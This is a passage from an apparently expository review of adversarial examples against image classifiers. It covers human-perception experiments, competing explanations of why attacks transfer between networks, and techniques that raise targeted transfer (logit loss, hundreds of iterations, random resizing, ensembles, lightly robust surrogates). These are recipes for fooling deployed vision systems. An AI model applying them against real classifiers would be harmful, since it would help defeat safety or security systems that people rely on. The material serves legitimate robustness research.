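Some individual pictures had a large effect. Slides from a 2018 talk by Elsayed include a photograph of a dog. Two of the seven people who saw the clean photograph called it a cat, compared with all seven who saw the adversarial version and one of the six who saw the flipped version. These pictures are striking examples from a large set, and each result comes from only a handful of people.

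### Weak points in the 2018 experiment

The success rates on the two held-out networks, 57 to 89 per cent, are weaker evidence of transfer than they appear, because both networks were close in design to networks in the ensemble. The ensemble included a ResNet-50 trained with the retinal layer and two versions of Inception-v3. The test therefore measured transfer to new weights and a different kind of training, but not to an unfamiliar design.

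Elsayed and colleagues also kept only the adversarial images that fooled all ten surrogates. This was reasonable for an experiment on people, since an image that failed on its own surrogates would be a poor test. But the success rates on held-out classifiers apply only to the images they kept, and an attacker who used every image might succeed less often.

For the false condition, they required success on only seven of the ten surrogates. Even this weaker filter could bias the results. A photograph of a fox, for example, might be easier to perturb toward "dog" than toward "cat", so more of the dog versions would pass. People might then choose "dog" because foxes look like dogs. The problem is probably small, because attacks with a limit of 40 rarely fail on networks whose weights the attacker has.

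A conference reviewer of the paper by Elsayed and colleagues raised the related objection that cats and dogs look alike when seen only briefly, which might explain the bias even if the perturbation had no effect. Balancing the two targets in the false condition answers most of this objection. The similarity between cats and dogs might make a subject unsure which to choose, but it would not bias the subject toward the attacker's target.

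The experiment did not test whether the attack needed ten networks to affect people. The only evidence on ensemble size is one photograph of a cat, perturbed toward "dog" using between one and ten networks, which looked more like a dog as the number of networks grew. The cat already resembled a dog before the attack, and the photograph was not part of the human experiment. The same photograph was also the only evidence that the retinal layer helped. Elsayed and colleagues suspected that both the number of networks and the retinal layer mattered, but left the question to later work.

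### Whether the pictures still showed the same thing

Elsayed and colleagues counted an answer as a mistake if it differed from the label people gave the clean photograph. This only works if the perturbation leaves the true class unchanged, since a person who answers "dog" is not mistaken if an attacker has changed a photograph of a cat until it really looks like a dog. Elsayed and colleagues assumed their perturbations were too small to do this, and pointed out that people with unlimited time generally still saw the original object. For one perturbed spider, four of six people answered "snake" after a brief look, but none of 13 did when they could look for longer.

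Veerabadran and colleagues later ran a larger test, in which 50 people classified the cats and dogs without a time limit. They got 13.5 per cent of the adversarial images wrong, compared with 8.9 per cent of the flipped ones. People still recognised the original animal in the great majority of cases, but the gap of 4.6 percentage points is within the range found with brief viewing. This casts doubt on the conclusion of the 2018 talk that the effect mostly disappears when people have time to look.

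Veerabadran and colleagues suggest another explanation for at least part of the gap. An adversarial perturbation lines up with the picture, so it can cover the details that distinguish a cat from a dog. Flipping the perturbation puts the same noise somewhere else. People could therefore make more errors with the unflipped version because it hides those details better, even if it adds nothing dog-like.

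### Smaller changes and unlimited time

To rule this out, Veerabadran and colleagues showed participants two altered versions of the same photograph side by side, with no time limit, and asked which looked more like a given class. Both versions came from the same photograph, so the original object could not determine the answer. The maximum-norm limits were 2, 4, 8 and 16, the range that ordinary attacks on networks use. Six ImageNet networks served as surrogates. Because participants took part online, on different screens and at different distances, the attack randomly rotated, scaled and shifted the image while computing its gradients.

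Three experiments, each with nearly 400 participants, asked slightly different questions:

- The first compared two versions of, say, a cat, one perturbed to look more like a cat to the networks and one to look less like it. Participants chose the version the networks favoured 3 to 5 percentage points more often than chance. Sharpening one picture and blurring the other might have had the same effect.
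- The second compared a perturbation toward a wrong class with its own mirror image, and found a bias of 5 to 7 points. The adversarial version looked more distorted, although a control experiment indicated that people were not choosing on that basis.
- The third perturbed the same photograph toward two different wrong classes. The bias was again 5 to 7 points.

The third experiment is the most convincing. For example, one version of an omelette photograph might be perturbed toward "cat" and another toward "truck". People judge which version looks more like a cat in some blocks of trials, and which looks more like a truck in others. Someone who always picks the sharper or the stranger picture gives the same answer to both questions, so they agree with the networks exactly half the time. A score above 50 per cent requires the two perturbations to differ in a way that relates to cats and trucks.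 The design also removes the fox problem, because both versions start from the same photograph.

Even a limit of 2 had a measurable effect. At this limit in the third experiment, people chose the version the networks favoured 52 per cent of the time, while a network that had not helped to make the images chose it 85.3 per cent of the time. A person who noticed the difference in 4 trials out of 100 and guessed in the other 96 would score 52 per cent on average. Such a small effect shows up reliably only because the experiment combined so many people and trials.

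The wording of the task may have contributed by leading some participants to guess what the machine would choose. Veerabadran and colleagues asked participants to use their own judgement but also told them that their answers would be compared with a machine's. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, had found that people can often anticipate the label a machine will give, even for pictures that look like television static.

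Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, challenged that earlier finding. They found that agreement between people and networks was weak and varied greatly between people and images. Much of the agreement they did find seemed to come from educated guesses, based on features such as colour and on the few answers available. When they controlled for these factors, agreement fell almost to chance. They studied conspicuous fooling images, so their result does not directly contradict a bias from small perturbations of photographs. But it is a reason for caution about any experiment that makes people choose between two answers they would not have given on their own.

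Veerabadran and colleagues also tested two ideas from the 2018 design. The retinal layer was not essential, and they found no reliably strong benefit from it. The surrogates did not have to resemble the visual system in structure either. When participants chose between an image made with convolutional networks and one made with vision transformers, both aimed at the same wrong class, they picked the transformer image 60 to 63 per cent of the time. The transformers' perturbations followed the edges in the photograph more closely, and people tended to prefer images whose perturbations contained stronger edges. But in a separate test against a third class, the two kinds of network biased people by similar amounts, with scores of 52.5 and 51.5 per cent.

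Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks are sensitive to some of the same subtle statistical patterns in photographs, and their experiments support this. They did not compare an ensemble with a single surrogate, so the suspicion that ensembling matters for people remained untested.

### Perturbations from adversarially trained networks

Images made with a single network can have a far larger effect on people if the network has undergone adversarial training. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, made images with one ResNet-50 at a time, trained either normally or to resist perturbations of various sizes. They showed each image for 200 milliseconds, without a mask, and asked people to choose among nine kinds of animal. The study had 119 participants.

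Most perturbations had a Euclidean norm of at most 30, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. For a 224 by 224 image, this is a root-mean-square change of about 20 on the 0 to 255 scale. About 90 per cent of the time, people shown untargeted images from the best adversarially trained network did not report the original animal. With targeted images, people chose the attacker's class about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for random guessing. Images made with the normally trained ResNet-50 had almost no effect at the same limit. Blending in a picture of the target animal, within the same limit, did not work either.

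The normal network's lack of effect here is compatible with the results of Veerabadran and colleagues. Naming one of nine animals is a much less sensitive test than comparing two nearly identical pictures, so a bias of a few percentage points could easily go unnoticed. Images made with the six-network ensemble may also have affected people more than images made with one network, but nobody has compared the two on the same task.

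The larger effect makes it harder to say that people were fooled. Under a Euclidean limit, the attack can concentrate its changes in part of the picture. A norm of 30 is enough to shift every colour value in a tenth of the picture by about 62 out of 255, which is ample for drawing a faint face or wing. When Gaziv and colleagues started from random noise, which contains no animal, people chose the target 70 per cent of the time, so the attack had evidently drawn something recognisable.

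More time did not help people much, either, as exposures between 100 and 800 milliseconds gave similar results. Elsayed and colleagues' argument that a longer look reveals the original object may therefore not apply to these images. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, found the same problem under a stricter constraint. They attacked an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, with a maximum-norm limit of 8. From a small test with people, they estimated that the original label no longer suited about 10 per cent of the attacked images. They call such images invalid, because a classifier that gives the new label may be right.

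Whether or not these count as errors, they reveal features that people and networks share. Adversarial training seems to push a network toward patterns that people also use, so an attack on the network has to change the picture in ways people can recognise. People are still less sensitive to the perturbations than these networks are. In the experiment by Gaziv and colleagues, a perturbation had to be about twice as large to disrupt people as often as it disrupted a second network with the same training.

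### Shared features without shared boundaries

Elsayed and colleagues took their results as evidence of "striking similarities" between the decision boundaries of networks and human vision, which is a stronger claim than the data require. A perturbation can push a person and a network in the same direction even if their boundaries are in very different places, as long as some of the patterns it adds affect both.

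Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, studied where the boundaries of four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers, two convolutional and two transformers, differ. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures for which one classifier favoured one class, such as "lion", and another favoured a different one, such as "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two classes, with ten people judging each picture.

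The classifiers predicted individual people's choices 48.6 to 51.3 per cent of the time, which is about chance, while the majority choice of the other participants predicted them 85.0 to 86.8 per cent of the time. The classifiers' scores are less damning than they sound, because the two classifiers being compared always disagreed. Only one could match a person's choice, so the four scores had to average about 50 per cent whatever people chose. The experiment did show that people largely agreed with one another on pictures that split the classifiers, and that none of the four classifiers consistently matched people's choices.

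A fairer comparison is with 17 other adversarially trained classifiers that Reznik and colleagues did not use to make the pictures. These classifiers agreed with individual participants 67.3 per cent of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3 per cent of the time. The pictures were chosen because similar classifiers disagreed about them, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary photographs.

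## 2019 to 2026: explanations from features in the training data

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues attribute transfer to patterns that different networks learn from the same data. Training favours any pattern that improves accuracy, including those that a small perturbation can reverse. Different networks are therefore likely to learn the same fragile patterns, and a perturbation that reverses those patterns should fool all the networks.

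### Useful patterns that a small change can reverse

Suppose there are two classes, with labels $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. A feature is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. It is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst permitted perturbation:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

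A non-robust feature correlates with the correct label, but a permitted perturbation can reverse that correlation. For example, suppose a feature equals +1 for every cat and −1 for every dog, which gives it a correlation of 1 with the label. If a permitted perturbation can shift the feature by 3, an attacker can change +1 to −2 for cats and −1 to +2 for dogs, so the worst-case correlation is −2. If the perturbation can shift it by only 0.5, the worst-case correlation is +0.5 and the feature is robust.

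Ilyas and colleagues describe non-robust features as incomprehensible to people, but people's answers to perturbed photographs show a small bias, which suggests that some of these features also affect human vision.

### Training on images that look mislabelled

To find out whether perturbations contain useful features, Ilyas and colleagues trained a new network on nothing else that could help it:

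1. They trained a ResNet-50 in the ordinary way.
2. They gave each training image a target class and used the ResNet-50 to perturb the image toward it.
3. They replaced the image's label with the target, so that a photograph of a dog might carry the label "cat".
4. They trained a new network on these images and tested it on clean images with correct labels.

If the perturbations exploited only quirks of the first network, the new one would learn nothing from them about real cats. On CIFAR-10, the perturbations had a Euclidean norm of at most 0.5 on the 0 to 1 scale, a root-mean-square change of about 2.3 on the 0 to 255 scale. In one version of the experiment the targets were random, and in the other each target was the next class in the list. These are the new networks' accuracies on clean test images, in per cent:

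| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Perturbed images, next class as target | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Random guessing would score 10 per cent on CIFAR-10. Restricted ImageNet groups ImageNet's animals into nine broad classes, and 118 of the 203 original classes it includes are dogs. Unless the test set was rebalanced, always answering "dog" would score about 58 per cent.

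With random targets, some of the accuracy may come from faint traces of the target that are robust features. Goh (2019) estimated in *Robust Feature Leakage* that such traces could explain at least 23.5 points of an 88 per cent accuracy. The next-class version is a stricter test because every perturbed dog still looks like a dog but carries the label of the next class, so a network that relied on the visible animal would misclassify clean dogs. The CIFAR-10 network trained this way gave the correct class 43.7 per cent of the time and the next class only 16.2 per cent.

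A control experiment used an adversarially trained network to make the perturbations, so the perturbations should have contained few non-robust features. The new network then gave the correct class 5.8 per cent of the time and the next class 65.5 per cent of the time, so it had learned from the visible animals.

To connect these features to transfer, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the next-class images. The better an architecture did on clean images after this training, the more often adversarial images made with the ResNet-50 fooled ordinary networks of that architecture. The trend also held when they counted only images that were classified as the target class. Shared non-robust features would produce this pattern, but five architectures are a small sample, and a general resemblance to ResNet-50 could also raise both clean accuracy and the rate of fooling.

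### Images that fool one network and teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that the result depends on how the attacker makes the images. The attack targeted one ResNet-18, $f$, and used ten others, $f_1$ to $f_{10}$, trained on the same data from different random starting points. It minimised

$$L(f, x', t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x', y)$$

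The first term moves $f$ toward the target, while the second keeps the other ten networks on the correct class. This reverses an ensemble attack, because any change that fools the other networks raises the loss. Nakkiran then tested the images on a newly trained ResNet-18 and repeated the next-class experiment with them. The figures are percentages on CIFAR-10.

| Attack and limit | Target reached, attacked network | Target reached, new network | Clean accuracy after training on the images |
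|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, maximum norm 8 | 99.6 | 52.1 | 23.7 |
| Nakkiran's, maximum norm 8 | 98.6 | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| Ordinary, Euclidean norm 2.5 | 99.9 | 82.5 | 33.2 |
| Nakkiran's, Euclidean norm 2.5 | 99.3 | 1.7 | 2.8 |

(The maximum norm is on the 0 to 255 scale and the Euclidean norm on the 0 to 1 scale.)

An image can therefore be adversarial without containing anything useful to another network. Nakkiran also showed how such quirks could arise. A ResNet-18 learned to tell nearly black squares from nearly white ones, with 10 per cent of the training labels wrong. Once it had fitted almost all the labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 per pixel on a scale from −1 to 1 reversed its answer on almost every test image. Stopping training after one pass through the data gave a robust classifier. The data contained no fragile pattern, so the weakness came from overfitting.

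Nakkiran also objected that the formal definition of a non-robust feature is uninformative, because every dataset contains such features. The criticism is fair, but the relabelling experiment doesn't depend on the definition.

In their reply, Ilyas and colleagues said they had never claimed that all adversarial images use features of the data. They added that the new images fitted their trend, because the images did not transfer and a new network learned nothing from them. This weakens the thesis as an explanation of adversarial images in general but strengthens it as an explanation of transfer.

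### Later tests

In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), Crawford, Khanna and colleagues measured how much a perturbation uses features of the data. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from new starting points and averaged their outputs. They measured how far the perturbation moved this average, relative to the typical distance between clean images of the two classes. A ratio near 1 means the copies respond as if the class had really changed, while a ratio near 0 means the perturbation exploits a quirk of the attacked network.

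On CIFAR-10, many of the smallest successful perturbations were quirks, while most larger ones changed features of the data. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that images with very small changes fooled hardly any network except the surrogate used to make them.

The measure is based on the assumption that transfer between copies indicates shared features, so it cannot by itself prove that shared features cause transfer. A separate check by Crawford and colleagues offers some support. They applied random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes to targeted images made with a limit of 16. Ordinary adversarial images kept the target label 95.1 per cent of the time, compared with 3.9 per cent for images made with Nakkiran's method, which usually went back to being classified correctly.

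In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Li, Wang and colleagues tested whether non-robust features also help models that learn without labels. They extracted robust and non-robust features from classifiers trained on labels and built a training set from each type. They then trained models on each set, both with labels and with three methods that don't use them: matching altered copies of the same picture, filling in hidden patches, and removing added noise. Finally, they trained a simple linear classifier on what each model had learned and compared its accuracy with that of the same method trained on ordinary images.

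On CIFAR-10, robust features kept at least 79.1 per cent of the ordinary accuracy under every training method. Non-robust features did well when models were trained with labels, but kept only 30.7 per cent in the worst case. Adversarial images also transferred poorly between models trained by different methods. Li and colleagues therefore call non-robust features shortcuts specific to a way of learning. This narrows the original thesis, because two models may need a similar training task, as well as similar images, to learn the same non-robust features.

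### More features than dimensions

Another proposed cause is the way networks store features. A layer with 20 units can hold only 20 directions at right angles to one another, but a network may need to represent hundreds of features. It can represent them all by letting their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. Most features are absent from any given image, so the overlaps usually do little harm, but an attacker can deliberately combine the effects of many overlaps.

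In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 units and reconstruct them. When they made each feature rarer in the data, the networks used more superposition and became easier to attack. Adversarial training reduced both superposition and vulnerability. Superposition can't be measured directly in real image classifiers, so their evidence from ResNet-18 is indirect. They also proposed that superposition could explain the relabelling experiment, because a perturbation might activate combinations of features that are useful elsewhere. They did not test whether attacks transfer between models.

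Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, did test it, in an artificial task. Each input value is evidence for one class, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. The network has to squeeze the inputs through a layer with fewer units than there are classes. If $v_i$ is the direction that the layer uses for class $i$, the best way to raise class $b$ over class $a$ under a Euclidean limit is to change the evidence for each class in proportion to

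$$\delta_i \propto v_i \cdot (v_b - v_a)$$

Suppose two networks each fit three classes into two units, with $v_1 = (1, 0)$ and $v_2 = (0, 1)$, and the attacker wants to turn class 1 into class 2. If the first network has $v_3 = (0.71, 0.71)$, the best changes to the evidence for classes 1, 2 and 3 are −1, +1 and 0. If the second has $v_3 = (0.71, -0.71)$, the best changes are −1, +1 and −1.41, so the largest is to the evidence for class 3, which is neither the original class nor the target. The cosine between the two perturbations is 0.71, so each would have 71 per cent of the best possible effect on the other network.

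The best attack depends only on the angles between the directions. Rotating all the directions together leaves the products $v_i \cdot v_j$ and the best attack unchanged. Stevinson and colleagues therefore predicted that attacks would transfer between networks with similar angles. With independent inputs, networks trained from different starting points had different angles, and attacks transferred 5 per cent of the time. When inputs tended to appear in pairs, the rate was 33 per cent. When a cyclic pattern linked all the classes, the angles nearly matched and the rate was 98 per cent. Stevinson and colleagues found no adversarial inputs in 1,000 attempts on networks with enough units to keep every class separate.

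The evidence from image classifiers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the logits. With two units in that layer, the overlaps between class directions predicted how a perturbation would affect the other classes' logits, with a correlation of 0.89, but with ten units the correlation was only 0.16. ResNet-50 and a third architecture showed the same trend. Widening the transformers' layer from two units to ten reduced the average overlap from 0.61 to 0.12, but raised accuracy under attack only from 11.5 to 13.8 per cent.

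The team takes this as evidence that a general lack of capacity doesn't explain the vulnerability. It also suggests that overlap in the last layer was not the main cause in these networks. Superposition in earlier layers might be the main cause, but the analysis did not identify the features there, as the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out.

### Changing pixels or changing internal representations

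Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues argue in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) that transfer depends on where the attacker makes the change. A pixel-space attack alters the image, while a representation-space attack adds a perturbation to the activations of an internal layer. An attacker who can only submit images cannot carry out the second kind.

Their argument starts from two networks that give identical outputs for every image but whose internal representations differ by a rotation $Q$. Changing the pixels must affect both in the same way. If the attacker instead adds $\delta$ to the representation, and the output depends on the representation through the weights $w$, the output changes by

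$$w \cdot \delta \;\text{ in the first network,} \qquad w \cdot (Q\delta) \;\text{ in the second}$$

For a random rotation in $H$ dimensions, the share of the effect that carries over averages zero and is typically about $1/\sqrt{H}$ in size, or about 4 per cent with 512 dimensions. Half the time, the effect that carries over pushes the output the wrong way. This result is compatible with the superposition account, in which a rotation also leaves the best pixel attack unchanged.

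Real networks do not compute identical functions, so Gupta and colleagues trained ten ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random starting points. They took 20 images of one class and looked for a single perturbation that would get all of them classified as a chosen target. Perturbations of the pixels worked as well, or slightly less well, on networks outside the ensemble as on those in it. Perturbations of internal layers rarely transferred, with occasional exceptions in the earliest layer they tried.

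Attacks that otherwise fail to transfer between models can succeed when the models have similar representations. Gupta and colleagues found that attacks on language models' internal representations failed between independently developed models but often worked between versions of one model fine-tuned on different data. The representations of those versions had an average cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for the independent models.

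The account gives a good reason why representation attacks fail, but it explains less about when pixel attacks succeed. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) notes that pixel attacks often transfer poorly from convolutional networks to vision transformers. The paper's own attack changes an image generator's internal code and submits the resulting picture, so it is not a representation-space attack on the victim in the sense used here.

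### What each account predicts

| | Reaching the chosen target | Architectures unlike the surrogates | Models trained on different data |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Non-robust features** | Should work if the victim has learned the same features of the target. Tested on CIFAR-10: 52 to 83 per cent between networks of one design. | Should work best on architectures that learn the surrogate's features well. Tested on five architectures. | Should work if both datasets contain the features. Not tested in the relabelling experiments. |
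| **Superposition** | Should work if the victim's class directions have similar angles. Not tested: the transfer experiments counted any wrong class. | Should depend on the angles, whatever the design. Not tested between designs. | Should fail if different correlations in the data lead to different angles. Not tested directly. |
| **Pixels or representations** | Pixel attacks should work if the networks compute similar functions. Tested between ResNet-18s. | Should weaken as the functions diverge. Not tested on image classifiers. | Should also weaken as the functions diverge. Not tested on image classifiers. |

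The tests of targeted transfer used ten classes and networks with the same design and training data, so they were easier than Liu and colleagues' single-surrogate attacks on ImageNet. Those attacks reached the target class at most 5 per cent of the time. Shared features could still explain this low rate if most of the perturbation exploited quirks of the surrogate, but nobody has measured how much of it does on ImageNet.

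There is slightly more evidence about training data. Szegedy and colleagues found that adversarial images transferred between networks trained on separate halves of the digits, which suggests that the patterns are not peculiar to one sample. Stevinson and colleagues found that the class directions settled into the same arrangement each time in networks trained only on CIFAR-10, but not in a vision transformer trained first on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. Under the superposition account, adversarial images should transfer less between the fine-tuned networks, but the team did not report any attacks on them.

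### Why several surrogates should favour shared features

Suppose an attacker can make only one of two changes to an image. The first exploits a quirk of one surrogate and lowers that surrogate's loss by 3. The second uses a feature that all the surrogates share and lowers each one's loss by 1. The first change is better if the attack uses only that surrogate, but in an ensemble of four it lowers the average loss by only 0.75, so the second is better.

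The gradients show the same effect. If surrogate $i$'s gradient is again the sum of a shared part $s$ and a private part $q_i$, the average over $k$ surrogates is

$$\bar g = s + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} q_i$$

If the private parts are unrelated and equally long, averaging shortens them by a factor of $\sqrt{k}$ and leaves $s$ unchanged. When each private part is $r$ times as long as $s$, the cosine between the average gradient and the shared direction is

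$$\cos\theta = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + r^2/k}}$$

For $r = 7$, this is 0.14 with one surrogate, 0.27 with four and 0.41 with ten. A small step along the average of four gradients would therefore have nearly twice the effect on a new network that shares $s$ as a step of the same Euclidean length along one gradient.

Nakkiran's experiment is the best evidence that this distinction matters in practice. It penalised changes that affected ten other networks, and this almost eliminated transfer to a new one, so the new network responded to the same things as the ten. Perturbations also tend to look more like the target as researchers add models, which supports the same conclusion.

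However, an image has so many pixel values that an ensemble attack may still exploit a separate quirk of each surrogate while staying within the limit. The four surrogates gave Liu and colleagues' images the target label far more often than the fifth network did, which suggests that the attack still relied partly on patterns that the fifth network did not share.

More surrogates may also add little if one already transfers well. Gupta and colleagues saw no clear benefit from using three, five or seven ResNet-18s instead of one, but the networks had the same design and training data, and perturbations from a single network already worked on the others. Averaging over surrogates also does not remove patterns they all share. A perturbation made using only convolutional networks may therefore rely on a pattern specific to that family and have no effect on a vision transformer.

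## 2019 to 2026: better losses, varied inputs and smoother surrogates

Using an ensemble steers an attack toward features that several networks share, but the attacker needs several networks to do it. Between 2019 and 2026, researchers found that an attacker with one surrogate can get much of the same benefit by changing the loss, varying the input or choosing a surrogate that was trained differently. The gains were largest for targeted attacks, which had hardly transferred from single networks before.

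*On Success and Simplicity* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2020, revised 2021) showed that an ordinary attack on one network could achieve targeted transfer about as well as methods that used an ensemble or special training. Earlier researchers had stopped the ordinary attack too soon, usually after 20 iterations or fewer, and had used a loss that works poorly over long runs. The usual view by 2020 was that targeted transfer needed either an ensemble or special training. One method trained a small extra classifier for every target class at every layer it examined. In 2021, TTP went further and trained a separate image generator for each target class.

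### A loss that fades as the attack succeeds

The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the target's logit is $p_t - 1$, so it approaches zero as the surrogate becomes convinced. Zhao and colleagues replaced this loss with the negative of the target's logit:

$$L_{\text{logit}} = -z_t, \qquad \frac{\partial L_{\text{logit}}}{\partial z_t} = -1$$

The table compares the two for a target with a single rival class.

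| Target probability | Target's lead over its rival, in logits | Cross-entropy loss | Derivative, cross-entropy | Derivative, logit loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.69 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 0.01 | −0.01 | −1 |
| 0.9999 | 9.2 | 0.0001 | −0.0001 | −1 |

Doubling the target's lead from 4.6 to 9.2 lowers the cross-entropy loss by only about 0.01. But a larger lead on the surrogate could still help a lot on another network, where the target starts further behind.

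Zhao and colleagues blame the fading gradient for the stall, but this can't be the whole explanation for an attack that uses the sign step. With one surrogate, the cross-entropy gradient with respect to the pixels is

$$\nabla_x L = -(1-p_t)\Big(\nabla_x z_t - \sum_{j \ne t} q_j\,\nabla_x z_j\Big), \qquad q_j = \frac{p_j}{1-p_t}$$

where $q_j$ is class $j$'s share of the probability that the target does not have. The factor $1-p_t$ shortens the gradient without turning it, and the sign step ignores length. Fading would stop the attack only when the computer's arithmetic ran out of precision. Ordinary 32-bit numbers round a probability to exactly 1 once it is within about 0.00000003 of 1, and the target's logit then drops out of the gradient.

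The two losses also change the image in different directions, because cross-entropy pushes the other classes' logits down as well as pushing the target's up, while the logit loss only pushes the target's up. Suppose the target is "lynx" and nearly all the remaining probability is on "tabby cat". A cat-like pattern that raises both logits equally then barely reduces the cross-entropy. An attack using the logit loss keeps adding that pattern, which may be needed to make another network stop predicting the original class.

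Two results fit this explanation. Zhao and colleagues tried a loss from Carlini and Wagner that raises the target's logit relative to the highest other logit. This loss does not fade gradually, but with ResNet-50 as the surrogate it did about 20 per cent worse on average than the plain logit loss. They suspect that lowering other classes' logits limits how much the target's logit rises. They also varied the target from the classifier's second choice for the clean photograph to its last. Cross-entropy did better for the second choice, with 89.9 per cent against 83.8 for the logit loss, perhaps because the attack there mainly needs to lower the original class's logit. For the last of the 1,000 classes, cross-entropy reached 25.1 per cent and the logit loss 52.8.

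Attacks can also be improved without replacing cross-entropy. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) divides the logits by 5 before computing the probabilities. If the target's logit leads that of a single rival class by 9.2, dividing by 5 cuts the lead to 1.84 and the target's probability from 0.9999 to 0.86. The division also spreads the remaining probability over more classes, so the gradient no longer concentrates on one rival. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) keeps the ordinary cross-entropy loss, then uses the surrogate's internal features to adjust the finished image. This raised the success rate of images made on ResNet-50 and tested on VGG-16 from 30.5 to 60.2 per cent, close to what Zhao and colleagues got with the logit loss.

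### Hundreds of iterations

Zhao and colleagues used 1,000 photographs from the 2017 contest and a limit of 16. Their attacks combined momentum, random resizing of the image and a slight smoothing of the gradient. With ResNet-50 as the only surrogate, these are the percentages of images that other networks assigned to the target:

| Victim | Cross-entropy, 20 iterations | Cross-entropy, 300 iterations | Logit loss, 20 iterations | Logit loss, 300 iterations |
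|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 26.9 | 42.6 | 29.3 | 72.5 |
| VGG-16 | 17.3 | 30.4 | 24.0 | 62.7 |
| Inception-v3 | 2.4 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 9.4 |

After 20 iterations, the choice of loss made little difference on two of the three victim models, so anyone who compared losses then could easily have missed the advantage. Untargeted attacks level off much sooner, which is probably why short runs had become usual. The full 300 iterations took about three seconds per image on one GPU.

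The results depended heavily on the surrogate. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, ResNet-50 assigned images made with the logit loss to the target class only 11.2 per cent of the time, and with Inception-v3, 2.9 per cent. Zhao and colleagues suggest that ResNet and DenseNet make better surrogates because of their skip connections, which carry a layer's output past the layers that follow it.

They also ran the attack on ensembles. In one test they attacked each of six Inception and ResNet networks using the other five as surrogates, so every victim had a similar design to some of the surrogates. Average success rose from 57.8 per cent after 20 iterations to 88.1 after 100 with the logit loss, and from 51.6 to 87.7 with cross-entropy. This test was too easy to show much difference between the two losses. When no surrogate shared the victim's design, the logit loss succeeded much more often than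 cross-entropy, and both did much better than with a single surrogate.

The comparison between the logit attack and TTP's trained generators covered ten target classes. With one ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the generators made DenseNet-121 predict the target class for 79.6 per cent of images, and the logit attack did so for 75.9 per cent. With four ResNets as surrogates, the generators succeeded on 92.9 per cent and the logit attack on 99.4 per cent. With a perturbation limit of 8, the logit attack succeeded on 44.5 per cent using one surrogate and 92.6 per cent using four, compared with 37.5 and 63.2 per cent for the generators.

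So targeted transfer required neither an ensemble nor a model trained for each target. But using several networks still helped a great deal, especially under the tighter limit.

### Varied inputs in place of more networks

Of the three techniques that Zhao and colleagues combined, random resizing mattered most. By itself it produced substantial targeted transfer, while momentum or gradient smoothing alone left success almost as low as before. At each iteration the attacker may shrink or enlarge the image by a random amount, pad it to a fixed size and only then feed it to the surrogate. If $T_n$ is the change made at iteration $n$, the gradient is

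$$g_n = \nabla_x J\big(T_n(x_n)\big)$$

When the image is randomly resized at each iteration, a perturbation that works only when it lines up exactly with the surrogate's pixel grid will help at one size and fail at the next. Over hundreds of iterations, such changes tend to cancel, and changes that work at every size accumulate. An ensemble similarly cancels changes that work on only one network, but random resizing needs only one forward and one backward pass through one network per iteration.

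Too few iterations may also explain why Huang's random distortions hurt targeted attacks in the 2017 contest, which limited computing time. A targeted attack probably needs many iterations when the image is distorted differently at each step.

The benchmark by Wang and colleagues suggests that varied inputs can partly replace extra networks in untargeted attacks. With ResNet-50 and momentum, adding random resizing raised success on the vision transformer ViT from 14.5 to 27.5 per cent, close to the 32.2 per cent reached by the basic four-network ensemble. On Swin, another transformer, resizing raised success from 28.1 to 45.3 per cent, but the ensemble reached 65.3 per cent.

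Stronger changes to the input worked better than resizing. Admix, which blends a little of another photograph into the image, fooled ViT 32.5 per cent of the time. Cutting the image into blocks, then shuffling and rotating them, raised the rate to 54.3 per cent, well above the basic ensemble's rate. That ensemble did not vary its inputs, but an attacker can combine an ensemble with varied inputs.

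Some of these methods take more computation than random resizing. *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2022) attacks the whole image and a random crop of it together, which takes two forward passes per iteration. It reports that Admix and two similar methods need at least five. Five passes through one network take about as much computation as one pass through each of five networks of the same size, so the attacker avoids finding and loading more networks but saves little computing time.

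### Surrogates with a little adversarial training

*A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) kept Zhao and colleagues' attack but changed the surrogate. It used public versions of ResNet-50 trained to resist perturbations up to various Euclidean limits. The most useful limits were tiny. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a limit of 0.1 over a 224 by 224 image is a root-mean-square change of about 0.07 on the 0 to 255 scale, far less than one brightness level.

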